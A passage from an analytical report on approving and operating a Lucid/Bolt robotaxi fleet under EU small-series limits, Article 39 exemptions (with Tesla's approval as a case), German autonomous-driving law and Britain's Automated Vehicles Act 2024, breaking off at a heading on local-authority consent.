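Robotaxis need the same two steps: technical requirements fit for mass production, and a line in the table for unlimited series. In its 2022 act, the European Commission planned to adopt the requirements for driverless cars in unlimited series by July 2024. That date passed, and in March 2025 Pierfrancesco Maran (2025), an Italian member of the European Parliament, asked in *Supporting autonomous vehicles and innovation in the EU automotive sector* when the limit would be lifted. Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, answered in May that valet parking would come "still in 2025" and the other uses by 2026.

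The Commission's date for robotaxis is the end of December 2026, but the change for valet parking came about six months late, and the June act left the other uses in the small-series scheme. Lucid and Bolt would therefore be unwise to count on the robotaxi change until both acts are published in the Official Journal.

Rules for robotaxis are also harder to write. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 16 metres from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time. The Commission could require a car in a car park to avoid every collision ahead of it. On a city street, someone can always step out too late for the car to stop, so the rules have to define which crashes a good system could not have prevented. The ADS regulation already does this for several emergencies, and the Commission can build on that. Member states may well want more tests before they vote to allow unlimited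 numbers.

A dual-mode Lucid would have a better chance of getting past the limit than one without a steering wheel. In the March amendment, the European Commission cited the new UN rules on steering and braking in dual-mode vehicles as one reason it could lift the limit for valet parking. Those rules help a dual-mode robotaxi just as much. A car with no wheel or pedals would need further rule changes, and Séjourné acknowledged in his answer to Maran that other technical rules would have to adapt.

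Lucid would then have to move its robotaxi from one scheme to the other, probably with a new approval for the whole car. It could reuse much of the evidence on the ADS. It will need a full approval for the private Midsize anyway, so the crash tests and most of the equipment should not delay the move.

If paid service starts in 2028 with a few hundred cars, the Commission could be a year or more late without blocking any of Bolt's registrations. A delay into the 2030s would matter more, because Bolt would by then be trying to add more than 3,000 cars a year.

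### A UN regulation as another basis

Many of the EU's vehicle rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose members write common regulations so that one approval can be valid in many countries. In the same answer to Maran, Séjourné said the European Commission was working towards a worldwide UN framework for automated driving by 2026. Such a framework would benefit Lucid by letting it use the same evidence in countries outside the EU that apply UN regulations.

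Adoption by the UN body would not by itself give Bolt more cars. The countries that apply UN regulations normally have six months to object before a new one takes effect. The EU must then add it to its own approval rules, which can take more than a year. For example, the Official Journal published UN Regulation No 171, on systems that assist a driver with steering and speed, in November 2024. The European Commission added such systems to the table for unlimited series in June 2026, in the same act as valet parking.

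That took 19 months, for a technology that leaves a human in charge. A UN regulation on automated driving could move faster, because the Commission has publicly committed to both projects. But it leads to the same table, so Lucid would have a different and perhaps better set of technical requirements to meet, and would still need the Commission to take the second step.

### National approvals and one car at a time

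A member state can also grant a *national* small-series approval, which lets it waive some EU requirements if it has set its own alternatives. The approval is valid only in that country, and each national market has its own yearly limit.

Lucid could ask other countries to accept the approval. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, those countries have two months to answer, and silence counts as acceptance. They may refuse only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the first country's requirements are not equivalent to their own. Such grounds would be easy to find for something as new as a driverless car. The route suits a pilot in one friendly country. It is meant for small numbers, so it is poorly suited to reaching 25,000 cars in eight years, which would require ten countries to take more than 300 Lucids each per year.

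The regulation also allows approval of individual vehicles, and its articles on this set no yearly limit. Carmakers can use this route for prototypes, and it may suit the test cars in Madrid. Approving a fleet this way would take 25,000 separate applications, each with its own certificate. An authority that agreed to this would in effect abolish the limit on its own, and other countries could again refuse to recognise the approvals if they thought the requirements too weak.

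### Article 39, step by step

The Article 39 exemption is for technology that the existing rules do not allow. According to the Dutch approval authority, the RDW, Ford used it for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla is now using it for Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets as well as motorways.

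Tesla's system is only Level 2, so it needs an attentive driver, who remains legally responsible, as Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads* explains. The case therefore shows how the procedure works, how long it takes and how governments behave in it, but not how safe a Level 4 car would have to be.

The manufacturer applies to one approval authority. It must explain why its technology is incompatible with the existing rules and prove with test results that the car is at least as safe as those rules would make it. Tesla's main difficulty was that the driver need not keep physically taking part in the driving. The Finnish transport agency Traficom describes this as the key difference from the assistance systems already on sale. Tesla applied in the Netherlands, where the RDW spent 18 months on testing and analysis, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s supervised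 self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*.

If the evidence satisfies the authority, it may grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country. It must then send its file to the Commission and the other member states. The RDW granted Tesla's provisional approval in April 2026.

**Recognition by other countries.** Any other member state may accept the provisional approval by writing to the authority that granted it, but none has to. Lithuania and Estonia quickly accepted the approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system. Finland's Traficom was still examining the system in June and approved it only in November, as Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported. By early December nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, had followed the Netherlands.

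**The EU vote.** The Commission then decides whether to authorise an EU-wide approval, and member states vote on its proposal in the TCMV. The proposal passes if at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it, so small countries can't pass it on their own. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they could block a proposal with Sweden and one more small country.

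### What the vote has cost Tesla so far

The voting rule gave the sceptics considerable influence. Sweden's transport authority recommended that the EU reject the system unless Tesla removed its *speed offset*, which lets the car exceed the speed limit by a chosen percentage, according to *Finland May Approve Tesla FSD Before EU's October Decision*, a post by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. France first said it would oppose the system as it stood, then decided in September to run its own tests.

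Tesla made concessions on much of this. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the company tightened its driver monitoring and cut the largest speed offset from 50% to 10%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the car can now be set to at most 55 km/h, down from 75. On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour.

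The TCMV discussed the file at two meetings without voting on it. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and that its draft agenda is the first to mention a vote. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU approval.

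If the vote succeeds, the approval will last at least 36 months, and the Commission may attach restrictions, including a maximum number of vehicles. The Commission must also start changing the ordinary rules at once so that other carmakers can use the technology. Just Auto estimates that this will take about two years. If the Commission refuses, the RDW must revoke the provisional approval six months later. Tesla could still sell cars built before then in the countries that had accepted the provisional approval.

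In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, complained that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving across Europe on the basis of one national approval. The complaint about secrecy is fair, since a decision of this size deserves public evidence. But the committee has not simply followed the Dutch approval. National governments sent Tesla back to change its product, which is roughly what a second review should do.

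### Whether Article 39 would help Lucid

Article 39 fits Lucid's problem badly. It exempts a vehicle from technical rules that its technology cannot meet, but a dual-mode robotaxi can already meet the ADS regulation. Lucid's obstacle is the limit of 1,500 cars a year. Lucid could argue that driverless cars conflict with some rule in the table for unlimited series, such as the one requiring a warning for distracted drivers. The Commission could answer that it has already created a scheme for such cars, which Lucid can use.

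Even a successful application might not remove the limit, because the Commission could set a maximum number of cars in the authorisation. It might choose 1,500 again, or 5,000 with conditions. The higher limit would help, but Lucid cannot base its factory plans on it.

Timing is also a problem. Tesla needed 18 months to get the Dutch approval and at least eight more to reach an EU vote. If testing of a finished Midsize began at the end of 2027 and took as long as Tesla's, the provisional approval would come in mid-2029 and the EU vote in early 2030. A car with nobody in the driver's seat would probably take longer.

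Article 39 sets no maximum number of cars for the provisional stage, so a willing country could in principle let Bolt grow beyond 1,500 cars within its borders while the Commission considered the case. But this would put Bolt's money at serious risk. If the Commission refused, Lucid would have no valid approval to extend when it changed the software, and a driverless fleet that cannot update its software would soon have to stop. Article 39 makes more sense for Lucid if it later wants a car too unusual for the ordinary rules.

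### Whether there should be a limit at all

The best argument for a limit is that nobody can yet know how often these cars will kill someone, and a limit could let regulators find out before many more people die. Suppose a system that passed every test turned out to cause one death per million hours, ten times the example figure in the ADS regulation. A fleet of 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would cause six or seven deaths in its first year, while a fleet of 25,000 would cause about 110.

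A limited fleet also produces the missing evidence. If one type filled its quota at the start of each year, it would log about 39 million hours in three years, more than the 30 million hours without a death needed to support the example figure. This caution matters more for software than for human drivers, because the same mistake can reach every car in a fleet on the same night.

The case against the limit starts with the fact that it spreads a developer's fixed costs over fewer cars. A developer has to pay for validation, mapping and a control room before it carries anyone, however many cars it runs. If those costs came to €100 million, they would add about €8,300 to each of 12,000 cars and €4,000 to each of 25,000. In a question to the Commission, Maran framed the case in terms of competition, saying that the US and China were moving ahead with deployment while fragmented rules held Europe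 back.

The limit was probably not what held Europe back in early 2025. By Maran's own figure, the US then had about 1,000 highly automated vehicles on its roads, so the whole American fleet would have fitted within one year's quota for a single European type. In his reply, Séjourné pointed to national traffic rules and obstacles to cross-border services. But a limit can discourage investment years before anyone reaches it, because investors in a factory or a fleet want to know whether they can grow.

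A stronger objection is that the limit applies to each vehicle type, although much of the risk lies in the software. If five carmakers each built one type around Nvidia's Alpamayo, they could register 7,500 cars a year between them, all vulnerable to the same programming error. A company with a single design would stay at 1,500 even after years without a serious crash. A limit on each driving system, which rose as the system built up a good record, would protect the public better and give Bolt a way to reach its 25,000 cars. The Commission can already set a tailored maximum under Article 39, so the idea has some basis in EU law.

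## Permission to operate in Germany

Germany, one of the two countries where Bolt wants to go after Madrid, already has a law for driverless cars. In 2021 its parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (StVG). The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to take driverless cars beyond testing and into regular service, at first within defined areas. The details are in an ordinance that took effect in July 2022, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022).

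Section 1e matters most to Bolt. It allows a car to drive itself if the car meets technical requirements, has an approval, stays within an operating area the authorities have accepted, and is registered. Section 1d defines the terms, and 1f assigns duties. The next three sections deal with data (1g), functions that a maker activates after the sale (1h) and testing (1i). The last three sections cover the ministry's power to issue the ordinance, exceptions for vehicles such as those of the armed forces, and a review of the law.

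### The KBA permit for the vehicle

Lucid, as the manufacturer, would apply to the KBA, the federal motor transport authority. Much of the file overlaps with the EU application. It includes a cybersecurity concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. Lucid must also show that the car can handle conditions that can occur in its operating area but nobody can stage in a test. The KBA brings in the federal cybersecurity office, and it checks the security measures on a car that Lucid must provide free of charge.

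The KBA picks test scenarios from Lucid's catalogue, and the tests must include drives in real traffic. When the car has to give way, it must stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority, unless Lucid can justify a smaller margin.

In Germany, the test cases must be able to show that the car is safer than cars driven by people. The EU's ADS regulation requires only that the car pose no more risk than a human driver. On paper, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would therefore pass the EU procedure but fail the German one.

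An even stricter condition is that the KBA may grant the permit only if the car neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers life and limb. No car could meet this condition if it were read literally. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, proposes replacing it with the absence of unreasonable risk, the test that international standards use. This change would be sensible, since the ordinance's annex already refers to reducing risks to an acceptable level.

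The ordinance sets no fee or deadline for the KBA's decision or for the approval of an operating area. German law generally lets an applicant sue an authority that has not decided within three months and has no good reason for the delay. But a company that will depend on the same officials for years may prefer to wait.

The federal government said in an answer published by the Bundestag that the KBA grants these permits for vehicles, not projects. A permit for another company's robotaxi would therefore not cover a Lucid, even if both served the same streets.

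### Whether an EU approval is enough

Lucid may not need the KBA permit. An Act of 12 May 2026 amended section 1e so that an EU type-approval under the ADS regulation can replace it, as can a comparable approval under other rules that apply in Germany. In the bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), the government called this a clarification and said it had left the wording open to cover future international rules. A UN regulation on automated driving would presumably qualify.

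Parliament amended only the ordinance's section on testing. The lists of documents required for the operating area and for registration still name only the KBA permit, or a foreign permit that the KBA has declared equivalent. A statute outranks an ordinance, so an authority should accept the EU approval. But an official who follows the ordinance's list could still reject Bolt's application because it lacks a document it does not need.

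If Lucid gets its approval from the Dutch RDW, Bolt could protect itself by asking the KBA to declare that approval equivalent. The KBA would have to find that the RDW had applied an equivalent standard. The difference between "safer than a human" and "no more risk than a human" might be an issue, although the KBA would probably be reluctant to call the EU's rules too lax.

The EU approval also replaces only the permit, so the technical requirements in section 1e still apply. One of them is that in an accident where the car cannot avoid doing some harm, it must take into account what is at stake and put human life first. Fischer (2025), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, warned that telling people and objects apart reliably enough for this still takes a great deal of technical effort. Fischer proposed allowing approaches that depend on the car's speed, which could presumably ease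 the requirement where a collision would do little damage.

### Whether a KBA permit could beat the 1,500 limit

The ordinance does not limit the number of cars, and the KBA can issue a general permit for cars built in series. Bolt might therefore be able to use German law to put more than 1,500 new cars of one type on the road in a year.

One possible route is for Lucid to get an ordinary, unlimited EU approval for the Midsize as a car with a human driver. The KBA would then grant a national permit for the ADS, or approve its activation after the sale under section 1h. The cars would not count towards the small-series limit because they would not have used that scheme.

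The case against this is stronger. The ordinance expressly leaves Regulation 2018/858 unaffected, and EU law now has its own scheme for cars with an ADS, which includes the yearly limit. It would be hard to present a Lucid as an ordinary car if it left the factory with a robotaxi's computers and sensors and was destined for a robotaxi fleet. Germany issued its ordinance shortly before the EU scheme took effect, which may be why the text does not deal with the overlap. Even if the KBA agreed, its permit would help only in Germany.

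### Approval of the operating area

Next, Bolt would apply for approval of an *operating area*, the streets within the ODD that its cars will use. This approval is Germany's version of the operating permission. Bolt would be the applicant because it would be the cars' *keeper*, the person or company that runs a car at its own expense and decides how to use it.

Each German state decides which of its authorities handles the application. Bolt must submit a digital map of the road network and describe the purpose and conditions of the service. It must also prove that someone can stop the cars and authorise manoeuvres throughout the area, and declare that it has the necessary staff and equipment. The application includes certificates of good conduct and driving-licence records for the people responsible. One approval can cover many cars of the same design.

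The authority then has to answer four questions:

- Can the car handle this area by itself, according to its permit?
- Do the roads meet the car's technical needs?
- Would the service significantly endanger people beyond the usual risk of local traffic?
- Do other public interests, such as protection from noise, stand in the way?

It may hire experts or require Bolt to pay for further reports. It must consult the local authorities concerned, but they have no veto.

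A robotaxi service from central Berlin to the city's airport could need approval from three bodies. The airport is just outside Berlin, in the state of Brandenburg, and the quickest way there is by motorway. The Berlin authority would decide on the city streets, the Brandenburg authority on the streets around the airport, and the federal motorway company on the stretch between them. They have to consult each other, but each makes its own decision. If the motorway company refused, Bolt would have to use ordinary roads or leave the airport out.

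An authority can also temporarily ban Bolt from carrying passengers when the service starts. Bolt would then run its driverless cars empty for a period, during which the company and the authority could see how well the service worked.

The authority must revoke Bolt's approval if a car drives itself outside the approved area, if Bolt no longer has the required staff, or if nobody can reliably stop the cars or authorise manoeuvres. It can suspend the approval if the roads temporarily stop meeting the cars' requirements, as might happen during long roadworks, and Bolt cannot show that the service is still safe.

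Bitkom worries about the requirement that remote staff be able to intervene "at any time", because mobile connections drop briefly when a car switches networks and an official could treat every gap as a breach. It wants the law to accept short gaps if the car has suitable back-ups. That seems right, because a car that can stop safely by itself does not become dangerous when it loses contact for two seconds. A gap of several minutes with riders on board is more serious, so it would be better for the law to specify how long a gap may last.

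### Registration

Bolt can register the cars only when it has the vehicle approval, the operating area approval and liability insurance. The registration office enters the area approval in each car's registration certificate, with the authority's name and the date. If Bolt loses the area approval, it must take the cars out of service immediately.

Because each car's certificate records the operating area, changing that area creates a lot of paperwork. If Bolt has 1,000 cars in Munich and the authority adds one suburb, the office may have to change 1,000 certificates. Bitkom suggests recording the area in a separate document. This seems to have no drawbacks, provided that the police can look up the current area.

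Bitkom also complains that the rules are unclear about whether adding a few streets requires a full new review. It proposes a short procedure for extensions that stay within what the car's permit already covers. This matters more to a robotaxi company than the first approval, since a service usually starts in a small area and grows street by street. But even a short procedure should include a check of the new streets, because one difficult tram junction can be harder for the car than anything in the original area.

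None of these steps lets Bolt charge a fare, for which it also needs a licence under the Passenger Transport Act.

### What the manufacturer and the keeper must do

Besides preparing its application, Lucid has to write repair instructions and give Bolt the main safety documents with the cars. Under the text sent to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber in which Germany's state governments vote, the manufacturer must also build the car so that the keeper can store the required data, and must explain the privacy settings to the keeper in plain language. Lucid, or a partner acting for it, must train Bolt's staff, because the ordinance accepts only training by the manufacturer.

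Bolt's duties involve more work. Every day before service starts, it must take each car on a short test drive and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety systems. Every 90 days, each car needs a full inspection under the manual. Each car also needs an official roadworthiness inspection every six months, twice as often as an ordinary German taxi.

With 1,000 cars, Bolt would have to do 1,000 daily checks and about 11 full inspections a day. If each daily check took 15 minutes, the checks would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. An employee works perhaps 220 shifts a year, so Bolt would need about 52 people for the daily checks alone. The ordinance requires them to be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years' experience in the motor trade.

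Bitkom wants to drop the fixed 90-day inspection interval and let the car's self-diagnosis replace the test drive. It would also allow trained mechatronics technicians to do the work after a course with the manufacturer. The qualification rule is the easiest to criticise, since finding a worn tyre doesn't require a master's certificate. The case against regular inspections is weaker, because self-diagnosis may miss a sensor that has shifted slightly on its mounting, which an independent check could catch. Authorities could start with 90 days and lengthen the interval once a fleet's inspection records showed few faults.

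### The technical supervisor

The keeper must appoint a *technical supervisor*, a person outside the car who can deactivate the ADS and authorise manoeuvres. Like the remote intervention operator in the EU rules, the supervisor may not drive the car remotely. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for instance, the car may propose crossing a solid line to get round it. The supervisor checks the car's data and authorises the manoeuvre if it is safe.

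Under section 1f, the supervisor must:

- assess manoeuvres that the car proposes, and authorise them if the data allow a judgement and traffic would not be at risk
- deactivate the ADS immediately when the car signals that this is necessary
- respond to warnings about the car's technical condition
- contact the riders immediately if the car enters a minimal risk condition

After such a stop, the supervisor must find out why it happened before letting the car continue. If a defect caused it, a person must drive the car until it is repaired. If the stopped car endangers traffic, Bolt must remove it from the road immediately. Bolt will therefore need crews near its operating area as well as a control room, which could be in another city.

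A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence and have no more than three penalty points.

The supervisor may use assistants who don't have to meet these rules. Without such assistants, a large control room would be very hard to staff. They need three years' work experience in transport or the motor trade, and the manufacturer has to train them at least once a year, with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. An assistant with a driving licence may authorise manoeuvres, so former taxi dispatchers could do much of the daily work under an engineer.

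Bitkom would go further and let a company be the technical supervisor, with its employees sharing the tasks. This would suit a fleet better than a rule that gives the role to one named person. However, an engineer who is personally responsible has a reason to object when the company puts too few people on a night shift. A reform could keep a responsible engineer on each shift and make the company responsible for the remaining duties.

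### Staff for 1,000 cars

Neither the StVG nor the ordinance sets a limit on how many cars one person may supervise. Most of the duties in section 1f begin when the car sends a signal, so one person can supervise several cars. Bolt still has to prove that someone can intervene at any time, and an authority could reasonably ask how many cars each person will supervise.

Suppose Bolt runs 1,000 cars day and night, with three eight-hour shifts. With *r* cars per person, it needs 1,000/*r* people on duty at any moment and three times as many shifts a day. An employee works about 220 of the year's 365 days, so the number of employees is

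(1,000 / *r*) × 3 × (365 / 220)

The last column of the table assumes that each employee costs €60,000 a year. The figures include assistants but not the crews on the street.

| Cars per person | People on duty | Shifts per day | Employees | Cost per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 600 | 995 | €164 |
| 20 | 50 | 150 | 249 | €41 |
| 50 | 20 | 60 | 100 | €16 |

A taxi that runs around the clock needs about five drivers, and a supervisor post staffed around the clock also needs about five people. With one supervisor on duty for every five cars, Bolt would therefore still employ almost one person per car, and would have to pay for the automated driving system as well. For 25,000 cars, it would need about 24,900 people at that ratio, or about 2,500 with one supervisor on duty for every 50 cars.

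How many cars Bolt can assign to one person depends on how often the cars need help. If each car calls once every four hours and a call takes three minutes, 50 cars keep one person busy for about 38 minutes of every hour. If each car calls every two hours, the calls take 75 minutes of every hour, more than one person can handle. Even if the authority allows 50 cars per person, Bolt therefore cannot operate at that ratio until the software seldom needs help.

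The average ratio of cars to staff also doesn't show how heavy the load can get at the worst moments. Bolt can handle ordinary clusters of calls by pooling its staff, so that whoever is free takes the next one. But if a power cut switches off the traffic lights in half a city, hundreds of cars may call within minutes. An authority should care more about Bolt's plan for such a surge than about its average ratio.

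### Testing before approval

Bolt and Lucid would begin in Germany with a *testing permit* under section 1i, long before they had a finished car. The KBA grants it to the keeper responsible for the development work, normally for up to four years, with extensions of two years at a time. It does not require an approved operating area. As the ordinance is worded, the permit covers any car used to develop automated driving, so Bolt should ask the KBA before sending out even a human-driven car to record sensor data.

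The applicant must describe the changes to the car and the functions to be tested, and provide technical data on the trials. The car must already have an ordinary approval, which is easy to get for a converted Lucid but harder for a vehicle built without a steering wheel. The May 2026 Act gave the KBA wider powers to exempt test cars from the technical rules, according to the Bundestag transport committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026).

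The main limitation is that a technical supervisor must be on site and able to override the automated driving system. The KBA can grant exceptions from most of the ordinance, but not from the section that requires this. Bitkom adds that authorities usually treat test riders as members of a closed, pre-registered group, so a company learns little about how the general public behaves in its cars.

Bitkom therefore wants driverless testing to be allowed between the vehicle's permit and the approval of the operating area, and later under the testing permit. Under the present rules, driverless trials without passengers can begin only after the area is approved. The authority therefore has to judge a driverless service before anyone in Germany has seen that car run without a supervisor present. Testing a few empty cars at night on a few streets would give it better evidence.

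### One authority or sixteen

The most serious criticism concerns the approval of operating areas. Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne are in four different states, so Bolt would deal with four authorities. Bitkom reports that they interpret the rules differently, take a long time and leave companies unable to plan. It wants every state to follow the assessment guide published in the transport ministry's gazette in 2024, and the KBA to take over the decisions later. Bitkom's members would benefit from faster approvals, so it is not a neutral source on the delays, but others report them too.

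At the committee's hearing in February 2026, Richard Damm, the KBA's president, proposed a single nationwide rule for approving operating areas. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, Damm (2026) also called for simpler approval of both vehicles and operating areas. In 2021 the states themselves asked for the words giving the decision to state authorities to be removed, according to a Bundestag document. Parliament nevertheless left the states in charge, and the May 2026 Act did not change that.

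The best argument for the present system is that local officials know where the school run blocks the road and which junction floods, while the KBA's expertise is in vehicles. The KBA could draw on that local knowledge by consulting the officials before it decided, as Bitkom's draft wording provides. Bolt would then have one set of forms and one standard of proof.

Bitkom also objects to duplicate safety checks. The KBA has already judged whether the car is safe, yet the state authority must consider the danger to road users again and may order new expert reports on what the car can do. Bitkom would drop the second safety assessment and have the state authority review only the roads. That goes too far, because a car that is safe in general may still be unsuited to a particular street, and the ordinance requires the state authority to assess that risk. Barring the states from repeating the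 KBA's tests of the car would be enough.

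## Permission to operate in Great Britain

A plan for large European cities would eventually include London, but an EU approval would not allow Bolt to run driverless Lucids there. Great Britain has its own type-approval system, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a separate law on driverless cars, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act does not apply in Northern Ireland, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

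Most of the Act had not taken effect by mid-2026. Until it does, companies can apply under a pilot scheme that combines older laws with the part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services (APS).

### British approval of the car

Lucid would apply to the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the British approval authority. When Britain left the EU it kept its own copy of the approval rules, including Regulation 2018/858, so Lucid could reuse much of its evidence on crash safety, lights and brakes. The EU's ADS regulation dates from 2022, after Britain had left, and never became part of British law, so the VCA assesses the ADS separately.

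A car without a steering wheel would be a poor choice for Britain. The Department for Transport (2026) warns in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, its guide for applicants, that cars with no driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the current rules. A dual-mode Lucid avoids this problem. The 2024 Act gives ministers a power to adapt the rules, but that power had not taken effect by June 2026.

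### The self-driving test

Under the full regime, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car only if it passes the Act's *self-driving test*. To pass, the car must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally.

A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car therefore does not qualify. A car would still qualify if someone in Bolt's control room answered its request for help, but not if that person had to watch live video, ready to press a stop button.

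A car drives "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic rules is acceptably low, so the test allows for an occasional mistake. A Lucid might pass for central London but fail for a Highland road in snow, so the authorisation has to specify the locations and circumstances in which the car passes. These are in effect the legal limits of its ODD.

### A careful and competent driver

Ministers must prepare a *statement of safety principles* that explains how they will judge safety. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these cars. Ministers must consult industry, road users and road-safety groups. They cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

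British courts already use much the same phrase for human drivers, who commit careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The British benchmark is therefore stricter than the EU's, which compares automated vehicles with manually driven vehicles in general.

If drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for 10% of driving hours and 40% of deaths, everyone else accounts for 90% of the hours and 60% of the deaths. Careful drivers would then have two-thirds (0.6/0.9) of the average death rate. At that rate, 25,000 cars would have about seven deaths a year, instead of the roughly 11 implied by the EU's example rate.

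The real ratio is hard to find because crash statistics do not distinguish careful drivers from careless ones. Assessors could instead ask whether a careful driver would have avoided each crash. This works well enough when a car turns across a cyclist's path, but less well for mistakes that people seldom make, such as braking hard for a shadow.

The aim of making roads safer overall could also cause difficulty. Robotaxis would probably reduce deaths if they mainly replaced tired drivers late at night, but if they drew people away from the Tube, they would put more cars on the streets, which would add some risk even if the cars drove very well.

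### Who answers for the car

*Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the official notes to the Act, explains that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for how the car behaves. Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car travels with nobody in charge, it also needs a licensed *no-user-in-charge operator*, which detects and deals with problems during journeys. One company may hold both roles. A company in either role must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

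| What goes wrong | Who answers under the full regime |
|---|---|
| The car breaks a traffic rule | The self-driving entity, which may have to fix the cause, compensate people or pay a penalty |
| A company hides or misstates safety information | The company, and in some cases its managers, who face up to 5 years in prison, or 14 if the hidden risk leads to death or serious injury |
| Someone runs a driverless car without an authorised system and a licensed operator | That person or company, with a maximum of 2 years in prison, or life if the car kills someone |
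| The car injures someone while driving itself | The insurer pays, under a separate Act of 2018 |

Riders carry no responsibility for how the car drives. If a car breaks a traffic rule, the self-driving entity avoids the sanctions in the first row only if the operator's breach of its own licensing rules was the whole cause. If Lucid is the entity and Bolt sends riders to pick-up points where the cars have to stop in a bus lane, Lucid could be liable for the penalties even if Bolt's pick-up map was the main cause. The companies therefore need to agree in their contract who pays.

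Ministers can also legally suspend or withdraw an authorisation over a single traffic infraction. They would be unlikely to ground a fleet because one car drove in a bus lane, but they do not need to wait for a serious crash if the cars keep making the same mistake.

### What is in force

The rules for authorising cars and licensing operators, and the new offences for running the cars, had not taken effect by June 2026. A few smaller provisions had started in January, including one that extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and software. The APS permit rules followed on 15 May. Fines for breaching a permit were not yet in force in June, so the main sanction was to restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit.

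In April 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) confirmed that the government wants the full regime in place in the second half of 2027. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) still gave 2027 as the planned year for the regulations.

Ministers have about a year to get the safety principles through Parliament and make detailed regulations on authorisation and operators. A call for evidence on the details closed only on 5 March 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. With this much left to do, a start in 2028 would not be surprising.

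### The pilot scheme

For now, a company that wants to run without a safety driver needs a *vehicle special order*, which exempts particular cars from rules they cannot meet. One such rule is a 1986 regulation against leaving a vehicle unattended, which an empty car would break whenever it stopped. The Secretary of State must also list the car under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as capable of safely driving itself.

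The VCA handles both steps. It audits the developer's processes, reviews the safety case and runs spot checks on roads, on tracks and in simulation. It already requires the ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, so Lucid and Nvidia would have to meet that standard before Parliament approves the safety principles. Much of the assessment follows the draft UN regulation on automated driving, so Lucid could reuse the file for a later UN approval.

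The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) checks the company that will run the cars, including its maintenance, control room and emergency plans. As under EU and German rules, remote staff may advise the car but not drive it.

The special order identifies each car by its chassis or registration number. This is not a great burden for a 50-car pilot, but it would be a slow way to add several thousand cars. Under the full regime, one authorisation can cover every car of a type, and the Act sets no yearly limit on the number of cars.

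Testing with a safety driver is easier. A developer needs a roadworthy car, insurance and someone ready to take control. Bolt could therefore collect driving data in London without a testing permit like the one it would need from Germany's KBA.

### The APS permit

The APS permit covers the passenger service and would replace the usual taxi licences. While Bolt kept to the terms of its permit, the law would not treat the cars as taxis, private-hire vehicles or buses. Private-hire cars must be booked in advance, and only licensed taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street. Neither rule would apply under an APS permit, so in principle it could allow a robotaxi to take bookings or street hails. The government expects most services to take bookings through an app.

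Bolt would apply to the DVSA, which grants permits for taxi-like services in England on behalf of the Secretary of State. In Scotland and Wales, the devolved governments decide. The application must cover the service area, the vehicles, staff training, complaints, and what happens if a rider falls ill or feels threatened. Bolt would also need cameras or some other way of monitoring the cabin. The DVSA can assess the application while the VCA is still examining the car, and currently charges no fee.

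The permit states the areas, the vehicles or types of vehicle, the period and any conditions. It can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months. In the government's consultation, 86 of the 137 respondents to the question supported shorter permits at first. One bus operator argued that companies need five years to recover what they spend on vehicles, software and staff, while some members of the public worried that long permits would entrench flawed systems.

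Short permits suit a pilot but leave little time to build up a record. A company can apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, Bolt would have to apply between the end of the sixth month and the end of the tenth. If it applied in time but the DVSA had not decided by the expiry date, the permit would stay valid, up to the five-year maximum.

### Consent from the local authority

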